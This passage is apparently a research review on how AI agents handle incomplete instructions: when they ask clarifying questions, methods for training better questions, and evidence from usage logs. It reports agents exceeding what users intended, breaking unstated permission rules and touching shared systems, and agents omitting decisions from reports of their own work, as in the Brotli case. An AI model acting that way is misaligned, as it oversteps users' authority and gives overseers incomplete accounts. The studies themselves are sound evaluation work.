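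Agents made more mistakes when the object was vaguer, even though they asked more questions. Among the runs in which an agent acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 68% with the clearest object to 9% with the vaguest, and the share that changed something they shouldn't have rose from 10% to 75%. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect shared systems (64% of runs) as when it wouldn't (66%). Depending on the model and harness, agents went beyond what the user had intended in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, or 27% to 46% of all runs.

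An omitted rule is worse, because the job still looks complete without it. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 48 tasks to five models in four harnesses, totalling 20,160 runs. They scored separately whether the agent finished the job and whether it followed the rules in the full instruction. Nobody answered the agents' questions. The researchers estimated how much answers would have helped by assigning each run in which the agent asked a question the average result for the same model and harness with full instructions.

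| Missing information | Finished the job | Kept to the rules | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 99% | 77% | — |
| Goal | 14% | 93% | 13% | 37% |
| Context, including inputs | 21% | 92% | 19% | 29% |
| Rules | 78% | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Agents that were not told the goal mostly failed to finish, partly because some stopped to ask and got no reply. Leaving out the rules did not change how often agents finished, but they broke the rules nearly every time, and answering their questions would have prevented almost none of these failures. The 0% result is harsh, since nobody gave the agents the rules they were judged by. It is still a useful warning for anyone writing instructions, because agents are less likely to point out a missing rule than any other omission.

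LHAW and *AM-Bench* use the word "constraint" differently, so this result does not necessarily conflict with LHAW's finding that asking helped a great deal with missing constraints. In LHAW, constraints include limits and thresholds that an agent needs to do the job, such as what makes a customer a "top" one. In *AM-Bench*, they concern permission, such as which files the agent may open, and the agent can do the job without them. An agent therefore has a reason to ask if the manager forgets to say how many days of takings to include, but not if the manager forgets to say that staff pay records are private.

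### The harness changes how often an agent asks

The same model can ask questions much more often in one harness than in another. Ji and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness, but in 10.5% of runs in OpenCode, an open harness, where more runs ended with a plan or a trial run instead. The researchers suspect that this is because the Codex harness gives the model an explicit way to ask the user, but they didn't test this by adding one to OpenCode. The rate also varied between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both harnesses it ran in, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in fewer than 2% of runs.

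Huang and colleagues found a similar difference. When information was missing, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked a question in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. But the best harness depended on the model. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised one DeepSeek model's success by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

Success with complete instructions didn't predict success with incomplete ones either. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the best of the five models when the instructions were complete, but on average they were the worst two when information was missing. The models ranked in the same order in the estimates that give credit for questions, so these two didn't come last because they lost marks for asking questions nobody answered. A manager who has seen an agent do well with careful instructions therefore can't assume that it will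 do well with hasty ones, or that the same model will ask questions as readily in another product.

### Going ahead on an assumption

An agent that notices a gap in its instructions can also state an assumption and carry on. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, looked for this in deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. To learn what people leave out, they asked three junior researchers to use such an agent for two weeks and reword any question that got an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording contained information the first lacked, most often the scope of the question, then technical terms, then preferences about the answer. Wen, Dong and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from existing test questions.

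The table gives the share of responses of each type when all three kinds were missing, as a range over three sets of questions.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

When the instructions were incomplete, scores for how well the reports met the original need fell by 26% to 65%. Citation accuracy didn't consistently fall in the two agents whose citations the researchers could check. A user therefore can't detect the problem by checking citations, because the report may be a well-supported answer to a different question. One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood, and its score fell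 by half.

The label "did not notice" is sometimes too harsh. A question about treating bleeding with this drug is still complete if it doesn't mention tonsillectomy. It is just broader, so the agent had little reason to suspect that the user meant something narrower.

In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than those in which the agent noticed nothing. But Wen and colleagues point out that the agents probably stated assumptions mainly when the question was hardest to interpret, so the comparison doesn't show that the assumptions did any harm. Stating an assumption helps mainly because the user can correct it, as when a manager reads "I counted the float as part of the takings" and fixes the total. The test left out this benefit because a grader scored the first report and no user could reply.

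### When the answer arrives

An agent that builds the wrong thing for an hour before it asks may not be able to use the answer. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this delay in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. In 84 of the incomplete tasks from LHAW, they turned off the tool for asking and inserted the missing information as a message from the user at a set point in the work. They set each point as a percentage of the number of steps the agent took with full instructions. The message might say "By the way, I should have mentioned" and then give the file format.

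| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, tool use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, coding | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, coding | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Constraint, coding | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

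In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was nearly as useful as having it from the start, but learning it at 30% was much less useful. These tasks took only 6 to 20 steps, so the 10% point came at the first or second step. The value of supplying a missing input fell more gradually with delay, probably because an agent can find some of the data itself in the meantime.

The figures reported by Gulati and colleagues don't support, as a general rule, their conclusion that an answer in the second half of a task leaves the agent worse off than no answer at all. In the coding tasks, late information still helped. In the tool-use tasks, agents given a missing input 90% of the way through fell below the no-answer baseline by about two successes among 28 combinations of task and model. The results are noisy enough that agents did better on coding when an input was supplied 10%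 or 30% of the way through than when they had full instructions from the start. The office tasks were so hard that the timing of information about the goal made no clear difference.

The researchers also ran 300 office tasks in which agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of them, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers consider these points too late for questions about the goal. However, it was in the tool-use tasks that answers lost value steeply with delay. In office work, even an answer given 10% of the way through didn't help with the goal. The timing looks poor, but these runs don't show that asking earlier would have led to more successes.

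An early answer is more useful, but the agent working with the racing database didn't know what to ask until it had explored the data. The best time to ask therefore depends on what information is missing. An agent can check what the user wants before it does anything, then look at the files and ask about the data before it builds anything on a guess. Real clients seem to settle many details early. In the Upwork conversations that Li and colleagues studied, some requirements were missing from the first request but disclosed later. On average, 69% of these came out in the first quarter of the conversation, although the messages don't show when the freelancers began work.

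### How deletion and simulated users affect the results

Incomplete instructions that people write usually differ from those a researcher makes by deleting details. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with GitHub reports that human reviewers had judged incomplete, and found that the real reports contained more error messages, code snippets, links and half-finished thoughts. A person may paste in the exact error but forget to say what should have happened instead, while a summary leaves out the error too. The summaries made the gaps more obvious but gave the agent less to work with, so they could have raised or lowered the scores.

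The researchers relied on deletion instead of using the real incomplete reports, mainly because nobody had verified complete versions to compare those reports with. Wen and colleagues got closer to real questions by copying the omissions they had observed. GPT-4o correctly told their rewritten questions from the real first attempts 58% of the time in one test and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. But the real questions came from only three people.

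Deleting information from an instruction also guarantees that the missing information exists and that the simulated user knows it. A real user may have left out the scope of a question because they hadn't decided on it, or didn't know enough to see that it mattered. For example, the manager who wants the cash sheet sent to the accounts department might not know that there is more than one.

Simulated users are helpful in ways that people aren't, and their rules differ from test to test. In *Ambig-SWE*, the user answers only from the full report and has no other information. In *HiL-Bench*, it replies "irrelevant question" to anything that doesn't concern a planned gap. In LHAW, it tells the agent to use its best judgment about everything except the deleted details, which also reveals that nothing else is missing. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) is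 the most generous, since any request for clarification on an incomplete task reveals the whole original goal. This fairly tests whether an agent notices a gap, but a vague question works as well as a good one.

All these users also answer at once, and asking them carries no penalty. On the tool-use tasks in LHAW, GPT-5.2 asked about 1.7 questions per attempt and completed 23 percentage points more of the work. On the office tasks, it asked about 1.6 and completed 3 points more. Suppose that the manager loses 2 units for each question, as in the earlier example, and 20 for complete failure, with partial progress reducing that loss in proportion. The questions on the tool-use tasks then save the manager 4.6 units and use up 3.4. Those on the office tasks save 0.5 and use up 3.2, so the manager would have been better off without them, even though GPT-5.2's score went up.

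Counting the best of three attempts also overstates how reliably the agents succeed. In the Codex harness, the models in *AM-Bench* succeeded at least once in three runs on 36% of the incomplete tasks, but they succeeded in all three runs on only 10%.

Finally, an agent can fill some gaps by looking up the missing information. Pu and colleagues' benign gaps are of this kind, and an agent does best not to ask about them. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a phone, separates missing details that are in the user's history from those only the user can supply, so it can penalize an agent for asking what it could have looked up. Agents don't always find the information available to them, though. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) measured how much of the information needed before coding appeared in the work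 of three coding agents. They covered the purpose of a change best. Codex covered only 42% of the points about how the code was organized and 42% of those about what the data meant, though an agent could presumably learn much of this from the code itself. A low score on an incomplete task can therefore mean either that the agent should have asked the user or that it should have read more of the material it had.

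## Attempts to make agents ask better questions

Agents may guess when they should ask because their training rewarded guessing. Developers train most chat models partly on people's preferences. A rater reads a conversation and ranks several possible next replies, and the model learns to write replies like the highest-ranked ones. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, argue that this puts questions at a disadvantage. A guess looks like a finished answer, while a question becomes useful only after the user replies, and the rater never sees that reply.

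Suppose 60% of managers who write "Send the sheet to accounts" mean the practice's accounts department and 40% mean the parent company's. An agent that always picks the practice's department satisfies 60% of them, while one that asks first could satisfy them all. But if each rater judges the reply by what they would have meant, 60% will prefer the guess to a question, and the guess will win a majority vote.

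Zhang and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation, and the evidence is mixed. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 conversations each from collections of emotional support, English lessons and appeals for donations. GPT-3.5 wrote its own version of each of the expert's messages, given the conversation up to that point. Its messages were 77.5% less likely than the experts' to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgment such as "I see". When a student said that being leader of the class was like being president or mayor, the teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 just said that this was great to hear and a big responsibility.

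To find out whether preference training was responsible, Shaikh and colleagues compared versions of the model Mistral with and without it on the emotional support conversations. With preference training, follow-up questions fell from 20% of messages to 16%, but acknowledgments rose from 12% to 19%. Clarifying questions went from 0.5% to 0.9%, too few to show a trend. According to the paper's abstract, preference training causes a general reduction, but only follow-up questions clearly fell. The models tested are also old.

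*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran the *HiL-Bench* tasks in commercial harnesses and found that some harnesses strongly discourage or block questions once the agent has started writing code. When the researchers added firm instructions to ask and an extra tool for asking, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 7% to 53% for Codex with GPT-5.5, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. Codex responded mainly to the words "MUST ask", while Claude Code responded more when the researchers withdrew its permission to skip a question if it thought the code contained the answer. A prompt can therefore change an agent's behaviour a good deal, but the right prompt depends on the product.

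### Judging a reply by what happens next

Zhang and colleagues address this by letting the conversation continue before comparing the replies. They started with questions that people had interpreted in different ways and created a simulated user for each interpretation. If the model asks a clarifying question, each simulated user answers according to their interpretation, and the model then gives its final answer. The training favors whichever initial reply satisfies the most users in the end. In the accounts example, the clarifying question scores 100% and the guess scores 60%.

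If the clarifying question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, so the model learns not to ask when everyone means the same thing. Models trained this way matched users' expected answers 4% to 5% better than models trained on ratings of single replies, and were 3% more accurate at judging when to ask. But the tie rule gives little weight to the user's time. A question that satisfies 61% of users beats a guess that satisfies 60%, even though everyone has to answer the question and it satisfies only one more user in a hundred.

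*CollabLLM* (2025) describes a more general version, which simulates how the conversation might continue after each possible reply and scores the whole conversation against the user's goal.

### Scoring a question by what it reveals

Another approach is to measure how much a question reduces the agent's uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. *CLAIM* (2026) describes a system that groups a model's possible answers by meaning, calculates the entropy of the groups before and after a clarifying question, and picks the question with the largest drop:

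$$\text{information gain}=\text{entropy before}-\text{entropy after}$$

Suppose an agent drafts ten emails with the cash sheet attached, addressing five to the practice's accounts department, three to the parent company's and two to an outside bookkeeper. The entropy of the addresses is about 1.5 bits. If the agent asks which department the manager means and nine of the next ten drafts go to the same place, the entropy falls to about 0.5 bits, a gain of one bit. Asking about the file format instead would leave the addresses as mixed as before, so the gain would be zero.

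Agreement among the drafts doesn't make them right, since all ten could go to the wrong department. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, avoid this in training by measuring the model's belief in the goal that the user really has:

$$R=\frac{1}{L}\big[\log P(G^*\mid x,Q,A)-\log P(G^*\mid x)\big]$$

Here $G^*$ is the true goal, written out in $L$ tokens (words or parts of words), $x$ is the conversation so far, and $Q$ and $A$ are the question and answer. The reward is zero if the model asks nothing, and positive if the exchange makes the true goal more likely. Early in training, the average reward reached about 0.15. For a goal of 20 tokens, a reward of 0.15 means the exchange made the whole goal about 20 times as likely.

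A model could earn this reward by asking "What do you want?" if the simulated user replied with the whole goal. Deng and colleagues therefore used a simulated user that gives information only when asked a specific and relevant question.

One group of researchers trained a small model to write questions for other agents that handled customer service for a simulated shop and airline. Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and success was 23.0%. The researchers also tried rewarding questions that a language model judged to be good, but this did not always help. With one of the agents, it lowered success to 13.2%, compared with 15.4% without questions.

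These gains are small. The test had only 50 airline tasks, so the average improvement of 5.4 points on them means each agent solved fewer than three more tasks. Missing information wasn't the main obstacle. The agent that solved 15.4% of tasks without questions solved only 18% when it had the user's full goal from the start. With the trained question writer, it solved 17.8%.

### Scoring a question by what it changes

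An agent can learn something about the user that doesn't help with the task. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user needs to arrive helps the agent choose, but asking which airline they prefer doesn't.

Their method runs the same task repeatedly from the same point, with the same hidden goal. In some runs the agent asks a particular question, and in others it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking something else. The value of the question is the difference in average results:

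$$\text{value}=\text{average result after asking}-\text{average result after carrying on}$$

A second model learns to predict this value, and the agent learns from the same runs. The researchers keep updating the predictions because a question's value changes as the agent improves. For example, once an agent has learned to look up last week's email, it no longer benefits from asking where to send the sheet. Average results fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points when the researchers stopped updating the predictions.

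With a small model, the method had the highest average score in all ten settings tested. On travel planning it scored 64%, compared with 50% for the best alternative and 44% for training with Deng and colleagues' reward. Some of the other leads could be due to chance, such as 24.9% against 24.2% on telecom support. When the researchers changed only how they chose which questions to try out in training, choosing by predicted value worked better than choosing by information gain in all six settings tested. In two of the six, information gain did worse than no guidance.

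The method still doesn't set a fixed penalty for taking up the user's time. The agent asks whenever the predicted value of asking is above zero, so the time spent answering counts only if the test penalizes it.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to programming, without training a model. Its system lists possible questions with two plausible answers to each, and drops any that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, each group has a majority output and the two majority outputs differ. For a program that adds up the day's takings, it would keep "Does the float count as takings?" because the two answers give different totals, and drop "Should the adding-up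 go in a separate function?" because the total is the same either way.

Fang and colleagues tested this with four models on 419 incomplete requests and 80 complete ones, with a limit of five questions each. About 45% of the questions concerned a real gap, and the questions together covered 38% of the gaps. The combined score, calculated like Ask-F1, averaged 41%, against 27% for the best alternative.

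But the final programs were hardly better. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a correct program for 57.3% of the incomplete requests, compared with 56.1% when it decided for itself whether to ask. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 64.6% and 62.5%. A model can guess a missing detail correctly without asking, or ask, get the right answer and still write faulty code.

Comparing outputs also fails to detect when instructions don't say what is permitted. If a program produces the same total whether or not it may read staff pay records, the system will discard the question of whether it may read them. Agents in *AM-Bench* also rarely asked about missing permission rules.

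### Questions the user can answer

Even a question about missing information is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) compared questions about software faults that could be answered from the full fault report with questions that couldn't. The answerable ones tended to ask for something the user could see or do, such as "Which Python version?" or "Share the stack trace" (the record of where a program failed). The unanswerable ones were often about the program's internal workings.

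As models asked more questions, the share that were answerable fell and success levelled off. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig then trained a small model, CLARITI, to write a few good questions before another agent started work. Using the agent's final success as the reward would have required a full run for every set of questions, so they used a cheaper score with four equal parts. A set of questions scores well if:

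- the request doesn't already answer them
- they are specific to this fault and don't repeat each other
- the user could answer them
- they seek the kinds of information that best predict success

To estimate the last part, the researchers looked at which kinds of missing information were associated with failure in 700 incomplete tasks. Details of the error seemed to matter most, though the estimates were imprecise. They then tested CLARITI on 250 incomplete fault reports, using the same coding agent throughout.

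| Who wrote the questions | Questions per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three tasks, so they performed about equally, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. Only about 37% of each model's questions were answerable, so CLARITI got roughly 1.1 useful answers per task and GPT-5 got 1.9. That CLARITI did about as well with fewer answers suggests it chose better subjects to ask about. It asked about the error in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5.

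When the researchers left answerability out of the reward, the agent's success rate fell to 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions do active harm by filling the agent's context with useless material. That may be true, but 34% of this version's questions were still answerable. The share was about the same for GPT-5 nano, which helped the agent solve 29.6% of tasks, so something else probably went wrong too.

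### Separating the search for gaps from the work

An agent writing code may not check whether it has understood the request. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) had one agent write the code while another followed its progress and looked for missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this pair solved 69.4% of software tasks with incomplete instructions, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs.

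According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the revised paper, the agent solved 54.8% of tasks when it couldn't ask questions and 70.4% with full instructions. The pair asked questions on 69% of tasks, about three each time. On the remaining tasks, it did about as well as the agent that couldn't ask (77% and 78%). These figures imply that on the tasks where the pair asked, it solved about 66%, compared with about 44% for the agent that couldn't ask, so the pair was good at identifying tasks where answers would help. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the work, while the pair asked most of its questions in the early and middle stages.

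The advantage was much smaller when Fang and colleagues tested the method on their own tasks. The method's combined score for asking was 27%, compared with 25% for models that decided for themselves. The final programs were slightly better with GPT-5.5 and slightly worse with Gemini.

In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about what the user wants from the model's uncertainty about its own predictions. A worker needs to ask the manager if they don't know which department should get the sheet, but should count the till again if they doubt their own arithmetic.

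### What the questions take from the user

If every question takes 2 units of the user's time, like a call to the manager, asking is worthwhile only if the penalty for a failure, $F$, is large enough:

$$F>\frac{2\times\text{questions per task}}{\text{rise in success}}$$

| Questions from | Questions per task | Rise in success over not asking | Failure penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 14.4 points | 42 |
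| GPT-5, on the same tasks | 5.1 | 13.2 points | 77 |
| Deng and colleagues' question writer | 1.2 | 3.7 points | 65 |
| Edwards and Schuster's pair of agents | 2.1 | 14.6 points | 29 |

Only the first two rows describe the same tasks, so the table doesn't rank all four. But at the manager's penalty of 20 for failure, none of the four would be worth the interruptions. If the manager can answer all of CLARITI's questions in one 2-unit message, the penalty needed to justify them falls to about 14, and they become worth asking.

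Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, measure efficiency by the number of turns an agent takes to get the information. Their score gives full credit for a missing detail that the agent recovers in the first turn, 0.63 for one in the second turn and 0.5 for one in the third:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{\text{missing details}}\sum_{\text{details recovered}}\frac{1}{\log_2(\text{turn}+1)}$$

Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-Coder both recovered about 64% of the missing details, but Qwen2.5-Coder took an average of 2.4 turns and scored about 0.37, while Qwen3-Coder took 1.6 and scored about 0.46. The best model, GPT-5-Coder, recovered 95% in 1.5 turns and scored 0.72. It usually asked its questions together in one message, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder tended to ask one, wait for the answer, and only then identify what else it needed.

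This score suits email better than chat because it counts turns rather than questions. An agent can score well by sending a questionnaire with 20 items, even though a user in a chat might prefer three short questions in a row. A test needs to count both turns and questions to judge the burden on a user.

### When the user is a person

Like most tests of agents, these experiments used simulated users, which are more helpful than real ones. In *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026), the simulated user is told never to contradict its earlier messages. Real users forget what they said, change their minds, and sometimes answer without checking. Both Deng and colleagues and Huang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods still need testing with real users.

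Suppose an agent is 80% sure that the cash sheet should go to the practice's own accounts department. It asks the manager, who is boarding a plane and answers such questions correctly only 70% of the time. If the agent always does what the manager says, its chance of success falls from 80% to 70%. When they disagree, it should follow the manager only if the manager is right more than 80% of the time. Training a model with a user who is never wrong doesn't teach it when to disregard an answer.

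Users also get tired, and if the manager reads the first two questions carefully and skims the rest, GPT-5's five questions will lose more of their value than CLARITI's three. Short lists of answerable questions should therefore still be better for real users, even if the measured gains turn out smaller.

In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) report that participants in their user studies strongly preferred a coding assistant that asked about vague requests. But that preference doesn't show that people will still answer carefully at the end of a working day.

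### Showing a plan or stating an assumption

An agent can't ask about gaps in its understanding that it hasn't noticed, but the speaker can spot them if the agent states its plan before acting. If the novice who misunderstands "cash up" first writes "At six I'll take the cash up to the office," the manager can correct the misunderstanding before the novice acts on it. Clark and Krych's directors caught mistakes in the same way when builders described what they were doing.

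Some coding harnesses have a planning stage, in which the agent reads the files and proposes its steps before it changes anything. During this stage, the agent can find gaps that aren't visible in the request. But the user has to read every plan, including the ones with nothing wrong.

Suppose an agent misunderstands 20% of its tasks and notices half of those misunderstandings. If it asks about the ones it notices, its questions prevent failures worth an average of 2 units per task and take 0.2 units of the manager's time, a net gain of 1.8. If it instead writes a plan for every task, reading each plan takes the manager 1 unit. If the manager catches every misunderstanding, plans prevent failures worth 4 units per task, a net gain of 3. If the manager catches only half, the net gain is 1. Plans are better than questions only if the manager catches more than 70% of the misunderstandings. If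 the agent notices only a quarter of its misunderstandings, that threshold falls to about 48%. Misunderstandings are harder to catch in a long plan full of obvious steps.

Agents can also report their assumptions after the work, but they often leave some out. Fang and colleagues built an add-on for Claude Code that reviews the finished code separately and lists the decisions that the user may want to check. On 40 small programming tasks, it listed 262 decisions, 116 of which were missing from the agent's own report. The add-on also raised, from 3% to 46%, the share of decisions for which the agent's final report explained what the request had left open, what the agent chose and what it could have chosen instead.

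In one case, the agent was asked to add support for Brotli, a format for compressing web data. It reported that it had done so and had updated the documentation. It didn't mention that Brotli wouldn't work for people with an older version of another package, even though the documentation said it was available. The add-on pointed this out. Its report took about 90 seconds to produce, after 40 seconds of coding.

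This experiment measured how complete the reports were, not whether developers read them or fixed more mistakes. None of these studies compares questions, plans and stated assumptions on the same tasks with the same users, so the choice among them depends mostly on reasoning. Stating an assumption helps only while the mistake is easy to undo, so it does little good after an agent has deleted a customer's records. Agents can't yet judge this reliably, since Ji and colleagues found that signs of possible damage had little effect on whether they went ahead. The manager can instruct the agent to get approval before deleting anything or sending anything outside the practice.

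## Records of how agents and users behave in real use

Chat services and coding tools keep logs of what real users ask for and how agents respond. Researchers who study these logs usually have to judge from the user's next message whether the agent should have asked a clarifying question, which they don't have to do in a constructed test.

### Questions and corrections in chat logs

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares three collections of English conversations. In two, people talked to OpenAI models, either through Bing Chat or through WildChat, which gave users free access in return for their logs. In the third, MultiWOZ, a person played the assistant.

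A language model labelled every message. It counted messages as clarifications if they resolved doubt about what the other party meant, such as "Do you want a story or plan to write one too?", and as follow-ups if they built on something already understood, such as "Can you make it longer?"

| | Language model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
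| User's turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| User's turns that correct the assistant or restate the request | 23% | 7% |
| Assistant's turns that give more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| Users' follow-ups for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |

Shaikh and colleagues emphasize that users clarified three times as often as the models did. But users and assistants have different jobs, and the people who played the assistant clarified no more often than the models.

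The difference in follow-ups is much larger, and some follow-ups may have served as clarifying questions. If someone wants a hotel and the assistant asks which part of town, the question could fit either label. Much of the researchers' early disagreement was about this distinction. The human assistants therefore probably did ask more than the models, but mostly through follow-ups. The comparison is also rough because the collections contain different tasks.

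The models often gave a longer answer instead of asking. This can work in a chat, because the user can ignore whatever they don't need. But an agent that isn't sure which accounts department should get the cash sheet can't safely send it to both.

### Whether early trouble leads to later trouble

The chance that a WildChat user would correct the assistant or restate the request was 12% at the start of a conversation, but 30% right after a correction. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%.

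This doesn't show that one misunderstanding causes the next. Suppose a fifth of conversations concern something the model does badly, and users correct 40% of its replies in those conversations and 5% in the rest. They will correct 12% of replies overall, but 28% of the replies that follow a correction, even if no correction makes another more likely.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found a similar pattern in 20,574 sessions with coding agents. They looked for breakdowns that the developer objected to. A session had a 52% chance of a breakdown if the previous session on the same project had one, and a 34% chance if it didn't. Poor project documentation could also explain this.

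The cause determines how much an early question helps. If the first misunderstanding leads to the others, one question could prevent them all, but if the task is simply difficult, the question might prevent only the first.

Shaikh and colleagues also trained a model to predict, from the user's message alone, whether the user would soon correct the assistant, ask for more or clarify something. It scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the wording of a request only weakly predicted these responses.

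They then used its most confident correct predictions to choose 1,740 test prompts. Models such as GPT-4o took the expected step on only 2% of the prompts that supposedly called for a question or follow-up. Those models are old, and some of the prompts don't obviously need a question. For example, many people who ask "What causes tailbone pain?" would rather get a list of causes.

### How often a coding agent stops to ask

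Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions with Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. Both became more common as tasks got harder, but questions increased faster, and the agent asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post by the software company Cosmic, the agent asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted in 7.1%.

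*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in logs that open-source developers had agreed to make public. Users interrupted Claude Code in roughly 4% to 5% of turns, more often than it asked for clarification (about 3%).

The two studies probably counted different things. Baumann and colleagues' example of an agent's question is a call to Claude Code's built-in tool for asking the user. Their logs contain 8,601 calls to this tool and about 229,000 prompts, or 3.8 calls per 100 prompts. That rate is close enough to 3% to suggest that they counted only these calls and missed questions at the end of ordinary replies.

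Anthropic used Claude to classify why the agent had stopped, and the reasons it reports go well beyond unclear instructions.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To get a password or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

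If these shares also hold for the most complex tasks, the agent asked about a vague or incomplete request in only about 2% of turns. The figure rises to about 8% if it includes choices between approaches, which often settle something the user left open.

How often agents ask also depends on the kind of work. In Baumann and colleagues' logs, agents asked in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, and in 2.7% when the user wanted an explanation or tests.

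Figures from other developers are even harder to compare. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, reports that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode. But these interruptions happen when a safety check blocks an action, and Cursor counts whole chats instead of turns.

### How new and experienced users supervise

Experienced users of Claude Code give it more freedom but interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 did so in over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

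Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

People may learn to supervise this way, but the figures don't prove it. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to continue, and they may have trusted it more from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings require approval for each action.

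Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements. So users often noticed during the work that the agent lacked something they could have included in the instruction if they had thought of it.

Users also interrupted when the agent presented a plan. In Baumann and colleagues' logs, leaving the planning stage was the agent's last recorded action in 14.7% of interrupted turns but made up only 0.1% of all actions. This suggests that people read plans and redirect the agent before it changes any files. The rate may also be high because the harness asks for approval at that point, which makes it easy to say no.

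### How many failures a question could prevent

Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. This is weak evidence that an agent asking questions in 3% of turns asks far too seldom. The count includes users who reported a bug or changed their minds, and a clarifying question would have prevented few of those cases. The model that labelled the messages was also wrong about whether a message was pushback in 21 of 100 test cases.

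Tang and colleagues used a stricter definition, which required quoted evidence that the developer had objected to something the agent did. A second check discarded nearly half of the candidate breakdowns. In command-line sessions, they found only about 5 breakdowns per 100 turns, although many of those sessions came from an earlier release of Baumann and colleagues' collection.

They attributed 11% of the command-line breakdowns to underspecified instructions, or about 0.6 turns in 100 by their own count. The same share of all the pushback that Baumann and colleagues found would be about 5 turns in 100. The agent asks in 3% of turns, which is between these two estimates, so the logs are not enough to conclude that it asks too little, though it may ask at the wrong times.

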